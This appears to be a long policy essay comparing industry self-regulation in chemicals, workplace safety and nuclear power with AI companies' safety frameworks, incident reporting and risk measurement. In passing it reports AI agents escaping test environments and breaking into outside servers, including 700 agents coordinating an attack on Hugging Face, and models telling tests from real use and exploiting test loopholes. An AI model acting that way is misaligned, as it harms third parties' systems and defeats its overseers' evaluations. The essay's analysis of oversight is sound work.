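The 69% reduction, from 4.31 accidents to 1.32, is hard to believe, though it would be a remarkable achievement for a code without penalties. The second row covers only some of the accidents in the first, so its numbers should be smaller. Yet the estimates imply that without Responsible Care, members would have had 6.70 of these accidents but only 4.31 accidents in total. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated each row separately, so the numbers didn't have to agree, but they can't both be right. The first two reductions are also significant only at the 10% level.

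Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also compared members' plants with non-members' plants that had similar observable characteristics. Members had 1.59 accidents per 100 plants a year, and by this method they would have had 0.66 more without membership, so membership reduced accidents by roughly 30%. This figure is more believable, though matching can't rule out self-selection. They estimate that even this smaller effect would have saved about $180 million a year.

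Any benefit seems to have faded. Li, Khanna and Vidovic applied a similar method to the years 1995–2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents among members. They suggest that the programme may have helped only its early members, or that other companies caught up.

Legal requirements were catching up with Responsible Care. OSHA introduced special rules for dangerous chemical processes in 1992. By 2002, laws and regulations covered 75% of the activities in the original programme, up from 13% in 1988, according to an early draft by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) on the programme's later years. Once the law required every company to do most of what the programme required, membership could make little difference.

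### Why the results might differ

If Responsible Care did reduce accidents but not pollution, the most likely reason is that companies had more to gain financially from preventing accidents. An accident can destroy equipment, stop production and lead to lawsuits and higher insurance premiums. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran use a figure of $26 million for the property damage alone. A company can often reduce the risk by getting senior managers to focus on safety and correct mistakes, and workers have their own reasons to cooperate. Cutting pollution often requires new equipment or a redesigned production process. Many of the chemicals in the register were not otherwise regulated, so a company that spent the money might get no financial return.

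This fits Coglianese and Lazer's model of planning, in which a firm left to itself carries out only profitable measures. Responsible Care made companies look for problems, and they had a financial reason to fix safety hazards but not to reduce pollution. A voluntary code may therefore work mainly by drawing managers' attention to changes that were already in the company's interest.

The association's motives may have had the same effect. King and Lenox argue that it was protecting the industry's reputation rather than the air or water. Another Bhopal would have hurt every member, while a plant that emitted slightly too much solvent each year would have hurt mostly its neighbours. Chief executives therefore had more reason to press one another to prevent explosions than to reduce routine emissions.

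Both explanations depend on the two results being real. But the accident finding is fragile, and some of the contrast may arise because the two studies used different instruments.

### Compulsory certification

Critics had long blamed Responsible Care's weakness on the lack of outside checks. In 2002 the association decided to make independent certification compulsory. From 2005, accredited auditors visited members' headquarters and a sample of their plants. All members had to complete the first round by the end of 2007 and renew their certificates every three years.

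Certification does not seem to have reduced pollution. In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They compared the change in members' emissions after 2005 with the change at other chemical plants, using instrumental variables to correct for self-selection. They could not detect an average effect, although their 2013 draft had reported a reduction.

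There is also no good evidence that certification prevented accidents. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) used the same approach to study 1,136 facilities over the same years and again found no significant effect.

The accident result is less informative than the pollution result, because every plant has emissions to report each year and very few have a serious accident. The larger sample in Li and colleagues' 2014 working paper had only 150 accidents in 16 years, about 55 of them at members' plants. Members had none in 2004 or 2009. With so few accidents, certification could have prevented a fair number without the study detecting it. The researchers also had to guess who belonged to the programme from 2002 to 2004, because the association refused to tell them.

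These findings cast doubt on Berliner and Prakash's view that auditors explain ISO 14001's better results. Responsible Care modelled its certification on ISO 14001 and let members obtain a joint certificate, yet members' emissions didn't noticeably improve. One difference is that most firms choose to get an ISO 14001 certificate, while Responsible Care's members had to get certified or leave the association. Firms that volunteer for an audit may already have been ready to change. Neither certificate limits emissions, so a member that wasn't ready to change could still pass.

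Responsible Care still requires outside audits, as the American Chemistry Council's *Driving Safety & Sustainability for the Chemical Industry* emphasises. More than 150 companies took part in 2023, and the trade publication 3E's *The American Chemistry Council Reports Banner Year for Responsible Care Program* links the programme to falls in some emissions and in recorded injuries. Falls among members alone do not show that the programme caused them, because members' emissions were also falling in the 1990s, when the programme seems to have had no benefit.

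### Certified safety systems

The evidence is more encouraging for ordinary workplace injuries. OHSAS 18001 was an international standard for managing health and safety at work, and the basis for the current standard, ISO 45001. Like ISO 14001, OHSAS 18001 offered outside certification but did not require any particular result.

In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (2024), Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel combined records from some of the world's largest certification companies with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics for 1995–2016. Because workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones, the researchers matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how each group changed. They estimate that certification cut injuries and illnesses by 20%, and those that forced a worker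 to change jobs or do restricted work by 24%.

This is one of the clearest cases of a purely procedural code improving an outcome. The good safety record of the workplaces that joined can't by itself explain the result, but a new safety manager could have both reduced injuries and applied for the certificate. The injury counts also come from employers, and certified workplaces might count injuries differently.

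Certification may appear to have helped here and not in the chemical industry partly because injuries are much more common than serious chemical accidents, so a study can detect a smaller improvement. Managers can also learn more from frequent injuries. A workplace with twenty hand injuries a year will soon find out whether new machine guards help, while a plant that has an explosion once in fifty years gets no such feedback. Certification was also voluntary, so it may have attracted the companies most willing to use it.

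The result may not apply everywhere. In Spain, certification was more common in industries with high accident rates, and certified firms were only slightly safer, if at all.

### Laws that require a plan

In the 1990s, 14 US states required plants that used toxic chemicals to study their processes and set goals for reducing the risk. These were management-based rules, like Responsible Care's codes, but they were compulsory.

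Laws that require manufacturing plants to plan but set no target can evidently still reduce pollution. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, tracked just over 31,000 plants in states with and without such laws. Plants subject to a planning law reduced their toxic releases by more than other plants did. They were also more likely to cut pollution at its source, for example by changing a production process.

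Plants in these states couldn't opt out, so self-selection by companies is much less of a problem than with Responsible Care. But states chose whether to pass the laws, and those that did may have been pressuring polluters in other ways.

Some of the apparent improvement may also come from plants that no longer have to report. A plant has to report a chemical only if it uses more than a certain amount, often 10,000 pounds a year. If it cuts its use from 10,100 pounds to 9,900, it can stop reporting, and all its releases of that chemical disappear from the register. Research on Massachusetts's planning law summarised by the EPA found that this could account for up to 40% of the state's apparent fall in releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* adds that closer monitoring can make reported releases rise or fall, depending on whether regulators can verify the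 reports.

Bennear measured releases in pounds, while the studies of Responsible Care weighted them by toxicity. A plant that replaced a large amount of a less toxic chemical with a small amount of a much more toxic one would improve on the first measure and could get worse on the second. So the contrast between the planning laws and Responsible Care doesn't prove that compulsion made the difference. That is still a reasonable guess, because a manager who has to show a plan to the state has less freedom to count office paper as pollution prevention.

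### The nuclear operators' institute

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the usual example of industry self-regulation that works. US nuclear operators founded it in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Like Responsible Care, it began because an accident at one company had endangered the whole industry.

INPO checks its members much more closely than the chemical association did. Teams that include experienced staff from other companies' plants inspect each plant about every two years. INPO then grades the plant and shares the results with the operators' chief executives, so an executive whose plant does badly has to face colleagues who know it. The industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums. Operators also share performance figures, such as how often their reactors shut down unexpectedly and how much radiation their workers receive.

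INPO has the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can close a plant. Joseph Rees, the leading scholar of INPO, called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO had twice given the commission its assessment of a plant. The commission then made its own inspection, and in one case ordered a shutdown.

King and Lenox identify two other advantages of the nuclear industry. It has far fewer companies than the chemical industry, so they can watch one another more easily. Government regulation also limited competition between electricity companies, so an operator had less to fear from spending more on safety than other operators. There are also few leading AI companies, but they compete directly for customers.

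Rees concluded that INPO had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. That claim is difficult to test because no comparable operators exist outside the institute. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note in the earlier version of their pollution study that when nearly all firms in an industry adopt a programme at the same time, researchers struggle to isolate its effect. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and the operators had learned from the accident. Plants would probably have become safer without INPO, though perhaps more slowly.

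The absence of another meltdown is weaker evidence of INPO's effectiveness than it seems. Suppose 100 reactors run for 40 years, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a meltdown every year. The chance of no meltdowns in that time is 0.9999⁴⁰⁰⁰, or about 67%. If the reactors were three times as dangerous, the chance would still be about 30%. We might therefore see a clean record whether or not INPO had made a large difference. TRB's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, a report from the US National Academies, makes the same general point about government rules meant to prevent rare disasters.

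The figures that operators share are more useful because unexpected shutdowns and radiation doses are common enough to count. They can show that a plant is getting worse before it has a serious accident. But they are still proxies, and the National Academies report warns that data on near misses and similar events may not track the risk of a major accident closely enough to serve as a legal standard. INPO very likely helped, since it found problems at particular plants and had several ways to make their operators fix them. No one has been able to measure how much of the improvement came from INPO and how much from the commission.

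## Can safety outcomes be measured?

We can't infer how much INPO contributed to nuclear safety from the decades without another American meltdown, and AI companies have a far shorter record without a catastrophe. For catastrophes, defenders of procedural codes can therefore argue, mostly correctly, that it is pointless to demand results nobody can measure in time to act on them. The argument is much weaker for smaller failures.

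### What a clean record proves

Surgeons met this problem when they began to report series of operations with no deaths or complications. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues reminded them that a complication they had not yet seen could still occur. They recommended a simple formula, now known as the rule of three. If something has not happened in *n* trials, we can be 95% confident that its probability in each trial is below about 3/*n*. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without accidentally cutting a bile duct can rule out only rates above about 1%.

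The rule follows from the chance of a clean record. If the event has probability *p* in each trial, the chance that it never happens in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*. The approximation works well for more than about 30 trials. For fewer, *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact 95% confidence bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

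Suppose 12 AI companies operate for three years without a catastrophe. That makes 36 company-years, so the record rules out only rates above 3/36, or about 8% per company-year. At that rate, we would expect roughly one catastrophe a year across the 12 companies. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 company-years, or 2,500 years for 12 companies.

The 8% bound is the highest risk that the record can't rule out, so the actual risk may be nowhere near 8%. People may have other reasons to think it is much lower or higher.

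The 8% figure is too low because it assumes that the companies' risks are independent. But the companies train their models in similar ways, and a jailbreak that works on one model may work on others. If all 12 companies failed or succeeded together, three years would amount to only three trials, and the exact formula would rule out only rates above 63% a year.

The rule also works only if the rate stays constant, but AI companies replace their models with more capable ones every few months. If only the last year's models resemble the current ones, the record shrinks to 12 company-years and the bound rises to 22%. A new model could make even that year irrelevant. Surgeons have the same difficulty when they change their technique, but they change it less often.

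Whether any events are recorded also depends on how hard people look for them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical researchers who see a report of no side effects to ask how thorough the search was, how many patients it covered and for how long. A company could easily overlook a stolen model or a user who got dangerous help and has not yet acted on it, though nobody would overlook a catastrophe.

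If a catastrophe did happen, investigators might struggle to trace it to a model. Suppose someone releases a pathogen after months of work with textbooks, laboratory manuals and an AI system. Investigators would need to see the person's conversations with the system and judge whether the person could have succeeded without it. If the person ran a downloaded model on a private computer, investigators might find no record of the conversations. The model's developer might also have replaced it several times before the harm was discovered.

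Researchers also have no obvious comparison group for judging how much harm the frameworks prevented. The leading American developers all have a framework, and companies elsewhere that lack one build different models under different laws.

### Tests that don't settle the question

Companies try to get around these problems by testing a model before release instead of waiting for harm. Tests can give a result within days, but the result may be hard to interpret. In February 2026, Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" in its assessment of biological risk. Its models passed most of the tests that were quick and easy to run, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them was not enough to show that the risk was high.

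Anthropic looked for better evidence, including through an extensive trial it supported in a real laboratory. The results were still ambiguous, especially because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. This lag will be hard to fix. For example, a six-month trial that began when Fable 5 was released would have ended after Fable 5.2 was released.

Anthropic adopted the stronger safeguards anyway, as a precaution. It had also hoped that when a model reached a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act, but its own uncertainty weakened the case.

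This account warrants some suspicion, because the ambiguity was one of Anthropic's reasons for loosening its policy. Still, the company drew the cautious conclusion about its own safeguards, and others have described similar problems. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written for over 30 countries and international organisations, found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A developer could therefore miss a model's dangerous ability before release.

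### What companies can count

Common failures can be measured much sooner than rare ones, as research on self-driving cars shows. American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report, that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that their rate is no higher. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Human drivers cause 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough for that comparison, and the same hundred cars could drive that far in about two months.

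AI failures short of catastrophe are also common enough to count. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) mentions dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses in other organisations' systems. Suppose the industry recorded 40 independent break-ins one year and 20 the next, with about the same amount of testing. If the underlying rate hadn't changed, a fall that large would happen less than 1% of the time, whereas a fall from one catastrophe to none would be almost no evidence that the rate had changed.

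But someone has to decide what counts as one incident. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, around 1,200 agents had found a shared message board, and 700 joined the attack. This could be counted as one incident or 700. The count also needs a denominator, such as hours of agent activity, because a company that runs twice as many agents may have more break-ins even if each agent has become safer. Better reporting can also make a safer organisation look worse, as with the factory injuries in Bangladesh.

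Companies can also measure how long they take to notice a failure and stop it. The public broadcaster KQED reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests. OpenAI could measure that delay after every incident and promise to keep it below a limit, such as an hour. This would be a promise about an outcome, and outsiders could check it without waiting for a disaster.

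Failure rates for safeguards are even easier to obtain, because testers can attack a system as often as they like. An earlier update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) examined prompt injection, in which an attacker gives a model inputs designed to get around its safeguards. In company-reported figures for models released up to July 2025, skilled attackers given ten attempts succeeded about half the time. The success rate had been falling, and these figures are a poor guide to today's models.

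An attack success rate means little unless the company also reports how many attempts the attackers made. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, a 50% success rate over ten attempts would correspond to about 7% per attempt, and a company could truthfully publish either figure. Bengio and colleagues add that nobody has a good understanding of how safeguards perform in real use, partly because companies release new models too quickly for anyone to collect systematic data.

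### Linking measurements to a level of risk

A failure rate is more useful if the company has decided beforehand how high it may go. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) proposes a way to do this, which SaferAI later used as the basis for its scores. The company first sets a risk tolerance, such as a 1% yearly chance of a certain amount of damage. It then chooses two kinds of proxy. A key risk indicator, such as the model's score on a test of hacking skills, measures how dangerous the model could be. A key control indicator, such as the number of successful jailbreaks per month, measures how well the safeguards work.

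The two indicators come in pairs. In a fictional example from the paper, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, must have protection at RAND's security level 3. This requirement is meant to keep the yearly chance of the model causing $500 million in economic damage below 1%. If the company can't reach that level of protection, it must pause development until it can.

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why the indicators belong together. Let *N* be the number of serious attempts to misuse a model each year, *h* the chance that an attempt causes a catastrophe if the attacker gets past the safeguards, and *m* the chance that the attacker does get past them. When the risk is small, the yearly chance of a catastrophe is roughly:

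risk ≈ *N* × *h* × *m*

With ten attempts a year and *h* at 2%, the risk is 0.2*m*, so the safeguards must stop all but 5% of attackers to keep the risk below 1%. If a new model raises *h* to 10%, they must stop all but 1%. A company that had published this calculation could not release the new model with the old safeguards and still claim to meet its tolerance.

Of the three, a company can measure only *m* directly, and even then only against the attacks its testers think of. Campos and colleagues suggest asking experts to estimate the other two. For instance, a panel might estimate which hacking task a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of planting malware in a large company by 10 percentage points. The experts would use a Delphi survey, in which they give their estimates separately, see one another's reasoning and then revise. Campos and colleagues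 concede that such links between abilities and harm are still hard to establish with current methods.

A company can also correct its estimates after releasing a model. Campos and colleagues suggest searching the model's usage logs for real incidents and adding new safeguards if the count reaches a preset number. If the original calculation implied two successful cyberattacks a year and the company found ten in the logs, it would know that it had underestimated the risk.

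### What incident reports record

Governments could collect much of this data, but California's SB 53 defines a reportable incident very narrowly. According to the law firm O'Melveny, companies and members of the public can report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Theft of a model or loss of control over one counts only if someone dies or is injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, which according to a California Assembly analysis means more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The main category that doesn't require actual harm covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

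Companies must report these incidents within 15 days. But the state did not consider the attack on Hugging Face serious enough to qualify, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The public learned the details from OpenAI and outside investigators. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later, and according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, those didn't trigger the law either. California could therefore report zero critical incidents in a year when several companies' models had broken into other people's computers.

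According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the companies also send the state, normally every three months, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are outputs that contain the companies' own judgements about what might happen.

The EU's Code of Practice, as published in 2025, covers more. Signatories must report serious incidents, such as deaths, major cybersecurity breaches and disruption to critical infrastructure, to the AI Office within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. They must describe the chain of events, the model's part in it and the cause, and include related patterns from their monitoring, such as data on near misses. This is close to what an accident investigator would want, although a near miss that isn't connected to a serious incident may never be reported.

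Neither California nor the EU seems to have published any totals yet. Starting in 2027, SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to send the Governor and Legislature a yearly summary with anonymous, combined figures. The office must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to the text of the law on CounselStack, a legal database. Withholding the details of an attack is sensible, but a count alone would reveal very little to an attacker.

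*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy. It concludes that California still has to ensure companies report enough about serious incidents. The governor's November recommendations would expand incident reporting. The most useful change would be to include unauthorised access to outside systems even when nobody is hurt, because those cases are frequent enough to show a trend.

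### A refinery with a good injury rate

Measuring the wrong outcome can be worse than measuring none, because it can give false reassurance. In March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which escaped and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180. BP had been tracking its injury rate, which had improved. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, investigated safety at BP's five American refineries and concluded in 2007 that BP had mistaken better injury rates for evidence that it was controlling its fire and explosion risks.

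The injury rate was accurate, but it didn't measure the risk of an explosion. Most workplace injuries come from falls, cuts and similar accidents, and a company can prevent many of them with gloves, handrails and reminders. These measures don't repair a faulty level gauge on a tower. A falling injury rate therefore gave managers no reason to think an explosion had become less likely, unless the same improvements reduced both risks.

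An AI company could make the same mistake. Its model might give fewer insulting answers every month, and fewer well-known jailbreaks might work on it, while the model's weights stayed as poorly protected from professional thieves as before. A more relevant proxy would be how often hired attackers manage to reach the weights, though this would cover only the methods those attackers tried.

The oil industry responded to Texas City by looking for better proxies. In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute published a standard for counting leaks of dangerous materials by severity, along with the times a safety system had to activate. Leaks are far more common than explosions, and an explosion usually starts with one. The equivalent for AI agents might be the number of unauthorised connections that a monitor had to cut off, reported separately from the number it missed. But people can manipulate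 even a good proxy once rewards depend on it.

### Limits in numbers

Aviation and nuclear power go further than AI companies by setting numerical limits on the risk of catastrophe. Campos and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's limit for failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely. Such failures must happen less than once per billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flight.

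The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted safety goals in 1986. Under one of them, a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' risk of prompt death from accidents. The commission also uses a more practical benchmark of one damaged reactor core per 10,000 reactor-years. The rule of three gives the length of event-free record needed to confirm each limit.

| Field | Limit | Clean record needed |
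|---|---|---|
| Aviation | One catastrophic failure per billion flight hours | 3 billion flight hours |
| Nuclear power | One damaged core per 10,000 reactor-years | 30,000 reactor-years |
| AI (fictional example from Campos and colleagues) | 1% yearly chance of $500 million in damage | 300 years for one company |

Aviation and nuclear regulators can't wait that long either, so engineers calculate the risk of a rare failure from the failure rates of individual parts, which fail more often. Suppose an aircraft has two independent control systems, each of which fails once in 100,000 flight hours. Both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Testers can measure each system's failure rate in a reasonable time, but the combined figure will be far too optimistic if a single fire can destroy both systems.

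AI companies also use several layers of protection, but they have much less reason to treat the layers as independent. If a model answers 5% of dangerous requests and a filter misses 5%, independent failures would let only 0.25% through. But a request that gets past the model is often carefully disguised, so the filter may well miss it too. The true figure could be anywhere up to 5%.

Calculating a risk as a number also makes it possible to correct the estimate from experience. The world's nuclear power plants have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and fuel melted in five reactors in the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years, more than twice the American benchmark. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since four of the five reactors were outside the United States and the one at Chernobyl had a notoriously dangerous design.

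Collman, Rogero and Brewer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, want AI companies to publish numbers too. Their paper, *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, examined five frameworks from 2023 to 2025 and found that none provided for estimating probabilities. They ask each company to estimate the total risk it is creating, how reliable its safeguards are, how often its tests miss a danger and how much remaining risk it would accept, and to explain how it reached each figure. A company that won't do this publicly should, they say, at least do it privately with auditors and regulators who have the power to stop it.

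Collman and colleagues particularly want an estimate of the risk from dangers nobody has thought of. Most frameworks list known threats and describe a response to each, which implies that any threat not listed is negligible. Even a rough guess of 5% for catastrophe from unforeseen causes would contradict that. They argue that a guess to the nearest factor of ten is useful, because a 20% chance of disaster calls for very different decisions from a 0.2% chance.

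One objection to publishing numerical estimates of catastrophic risk is that they would be falsely precise. No one has data on AI catastrophes, and experts disagree widely about how likely they are. A company that published "0.3% a year" might make a guess look like a measurement. It would also have a strong incentive to choose a low figure. By the rule of three, it would take about a thousand company-years without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that the risk was no higher than 0.3% a year.

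Collman and colleagues expect people to dispute the numbers and regard this as their main benefit, since a company would have to show its reasoning to defend them. They also point to NASA, which publishes estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure. NASA's history offers evidence both for and against relying on such estimates. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, some managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers' estimates were closer to 1 in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, so the managers' figure was both falsely precise and far too low. But because they had given a number, Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, could show that it was absurd. It implied that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for over 270 years and expect to lose only one. He would have found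 it much harder to refute a claim that the risk was acceptably low.

AI companies don't need precise numbers to get most of this benefit. Stelling and colleagues point out that an explicit risk tolerance makes it easier to notice when a company later weakens its standards. A company could publish its risk estimate as a range, such as 0.1% to 5% a year, with the assumptions behind each end and the figure at which it would stop. It would have much better data on its filter's failure rate than on the chance of catastrophe, and it should state how well supported each estimate is.

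## Why do companies promise steps rather than results?

AI companies could promise many more results than they do, such as a limit on break-ins by their own agents. So the difficulty of measuring catastrophes only partly explains why they promise steps instead. Other reasons involve control, lawsuits, rivals, reputation and how people negotiate codes.

### What a company controls

A company can control whether it runs a test, but not how other people use its model. In the rough formula for the yearly risk of a catastrophe, *N* × *h* × *m*, the company mainly works on *m*, the chance that an attacker gets past its safeguards. If it halves *m* in a year when the number of attempts triples, the risk still rises by 50%. A company that had promised to keep risk at a certain level would then have broken its promise, even though its safeguards had improved.

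Anthropic reasons this way in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It expects to meet its own recommended standard for known chemical and biological weapons, but says it "cannot make guarantees about an evolving landscape with continually adaptive attackers". It has a similar reservation about sabotage by AI systems, because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. This reservation is more troubling because it concerns the behaviour of Anthropic's own products.

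Lack of control is a good reason not to promise that no catastrophe will happen, but a weaker reason not to promise anything narrower, because businesses often promise results they only partly control. Cloud computing companies commonly promise that a service will be available 99.9% of the time, which allows about 43 minutes of failure in a 30-day month. Storms and damaged cables can also cause failures, so the companies list exceptions and limit compensation. An AI company could make a similar promise about the share of jailbreaks that succeed in a specified test.

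### What a court can enforce

American courts call a statement "puffery" if it is too vague for a reasonable person to rely on. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), investors sued a health insurer after the government punished it for breaking Medicare rules. They pointed to its code of ethics, which stressed the importance of obeying the law. A federal appeals court ruled against them and called such statements a textbook example of puffery.

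Wording also mattered in *Doe v. Wal-Mart* (2009), in which workers at foreign factories argued that the retailer had a duty to enforce its supplier code. The appeals court disagreed because Wal-Mart had reserved the right to inspect its suppliers but had not promised to do so.

Specific claims carry more legal risk than vague ones. After an explosion killed 29 miners at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch mine in 2010, investors accused the company of misleading them about safety, partly by publishing an injury rate that was too low. A judge let the case go ahead, and Massey's new owner settled for $265 million. Courts sometimes object to general assurances too, when the managers who gave them knew of specific problems. But a cautious lawyer would still prefer "we work to reduce injuries" to a specific injury rate.

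Even an honest company can appear to break a numerical promise. Suppose it promises that no more than 1% of jailbreak attempts will succeed, and the true rate is 0.8%. A tester who makes 1,000 attempts should expect eight successes, but has about an 18% chance of getting more than ten. With 10,000 attempts, the chance of a false alarm falls to about 1%. The company could solve this problem by specifying the size of the test.

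Fear of lawsuits is a weaker excuse for not publishing risk estimates. According to a California Assembly analysis, SB 53 doesn't penalize false statements if the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. So an honest estimate that later proved too low should be safe under that law.

### A separate framework for California

SB 53 allows a rare comparison between what one company promises voluntarily and what it promises when the state can fine it. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it listed public accountability for the commitments in companies' frameworks as a benefit, and gave its Responsible Scaling Policy as an example of the practices the bill would formalise. But to comply with the law, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework rather than using that policy. It did so on 19 December 2025, 13 days before the law took effect, and was the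 first major AI company to describe its compliance plans, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

The Midas Project, a group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, accuses Anthropic of keeping its serious promises out of its enforceable compliance framework. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher calls the framework "significantly thinner" and says it defines risk tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them. Gallagher argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the framework, because the company designed it to be easy to pass.

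Anthropic gives a different reason for separating its compliance framework from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The framework covers legal requirements, while the policy describes what the company considers best practice, even where that goes beyond or differs from the law. In version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic adds that it wants to keep the policy focused on its most important measures rather than expand it to cover every obligation.

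This explanation has some merit. The compliance framework covers cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear weapons, none of which has a threshold in version 3.0. It therefore covers a broader range of risks, even if Gallagher is right that it promises less about each one. A company that could be fined over any ambitious sentence might also write fewer of them, and the public would then lose the more detailed policy.

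But that last point is effectively an admission that liability makes promises weaker. When Anthropic announced its compliance framework, it also praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies couldn't quietly abandon their commitments as competition grew. Two months later, it dropped its best-known commitment from the policy it had kept outside the law's scope.

Filing the Responsible Scaling Policy with the state might not have kept that commitment in place. SB 53 lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, and Anthropic published both at once. Separating the documents mainly protected the company from the risk of a fine for breaking the commitment while it was still in force.

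### The promise Anthropic dropped

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". Anthropic never said what level was acceptable, so outsiders could not have checked whether it met the commitment. But this was still a promise about a result, and Anthropic was supposed to pause if its safeguards fell short. Version 3.0 of the policy replaced that promise with regular risk reports, a roadmap of non-binding goals and some commitments that depend on what rivals do.

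Anthropic blamed ambiguous test results, a political climate hostile to regulation, and requirements that it could hardly meet alone. For the most capable models, the old policy seemed to call for protection against the best-equipped government hackers. Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes that level of security as "currently not possible" and predicts that companies will need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the future requirements loosely enough to meet them, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

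Its main argument was about competition. Suppose a careful company and a careless one each serve half the market. The yearly chance of a catastrophe would be 1% if the careful company served everyone and 3% if the careless one did. With the market split, the risk is about 2%. If the careful company keeps its promise to pause and all its customers switch to the careless one, the risk rises to 3%.

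This argument depends on customers switching and on the careless company behaving the same way with or without a rival. If the careless company is rushing mainly because it fears the careful one, a pause might let it slow down. A pause might also convince a government that the danger is real.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, thinks a pause would be more likely to backfire in the present climate. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he argues that some companies close behind the leaders would treat it as an opportunity, and that Anthropic would look alarmist because it can't yet prove its models are dangerous. He doesn't rule out a pause in other circumstances, but says he can't define those circumstances well enough to commit the company to pausing.

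Karnofsky also denies that AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, where everyone would be better off if all held back but each can gain by racing ahead. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company can usefully offer to hold back if the others do. But that offer won't persuade a rival that would rather race even if everyone else were willing to stop.

Version 3.0 includes some offers of this kind anyway. In one, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard, but only if it can do so at a similar or lower cost. It doesn't promise to delay a model in the meantime.

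Since then, Anthropic's leaders have asked for legal restraints that the company won't accept alone. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. The statement said that every company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower improvement in AI capabilities.

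Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing was more guarded. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company would let outside evaluators work inside it whatever its rivals did, but would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. It also told investors that it would lose to competitors if it failed to automate AI research.

In November, Amodei proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five of them, including risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and a speed limit on AI systems that improve their own successors. Embedded evaluators are a procedure, and Anthropic was already prepared to accept them voluntarily. The speed limit is much closer to a result, and Amodei wants it to bind everyone.

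### The pressure to find nothing

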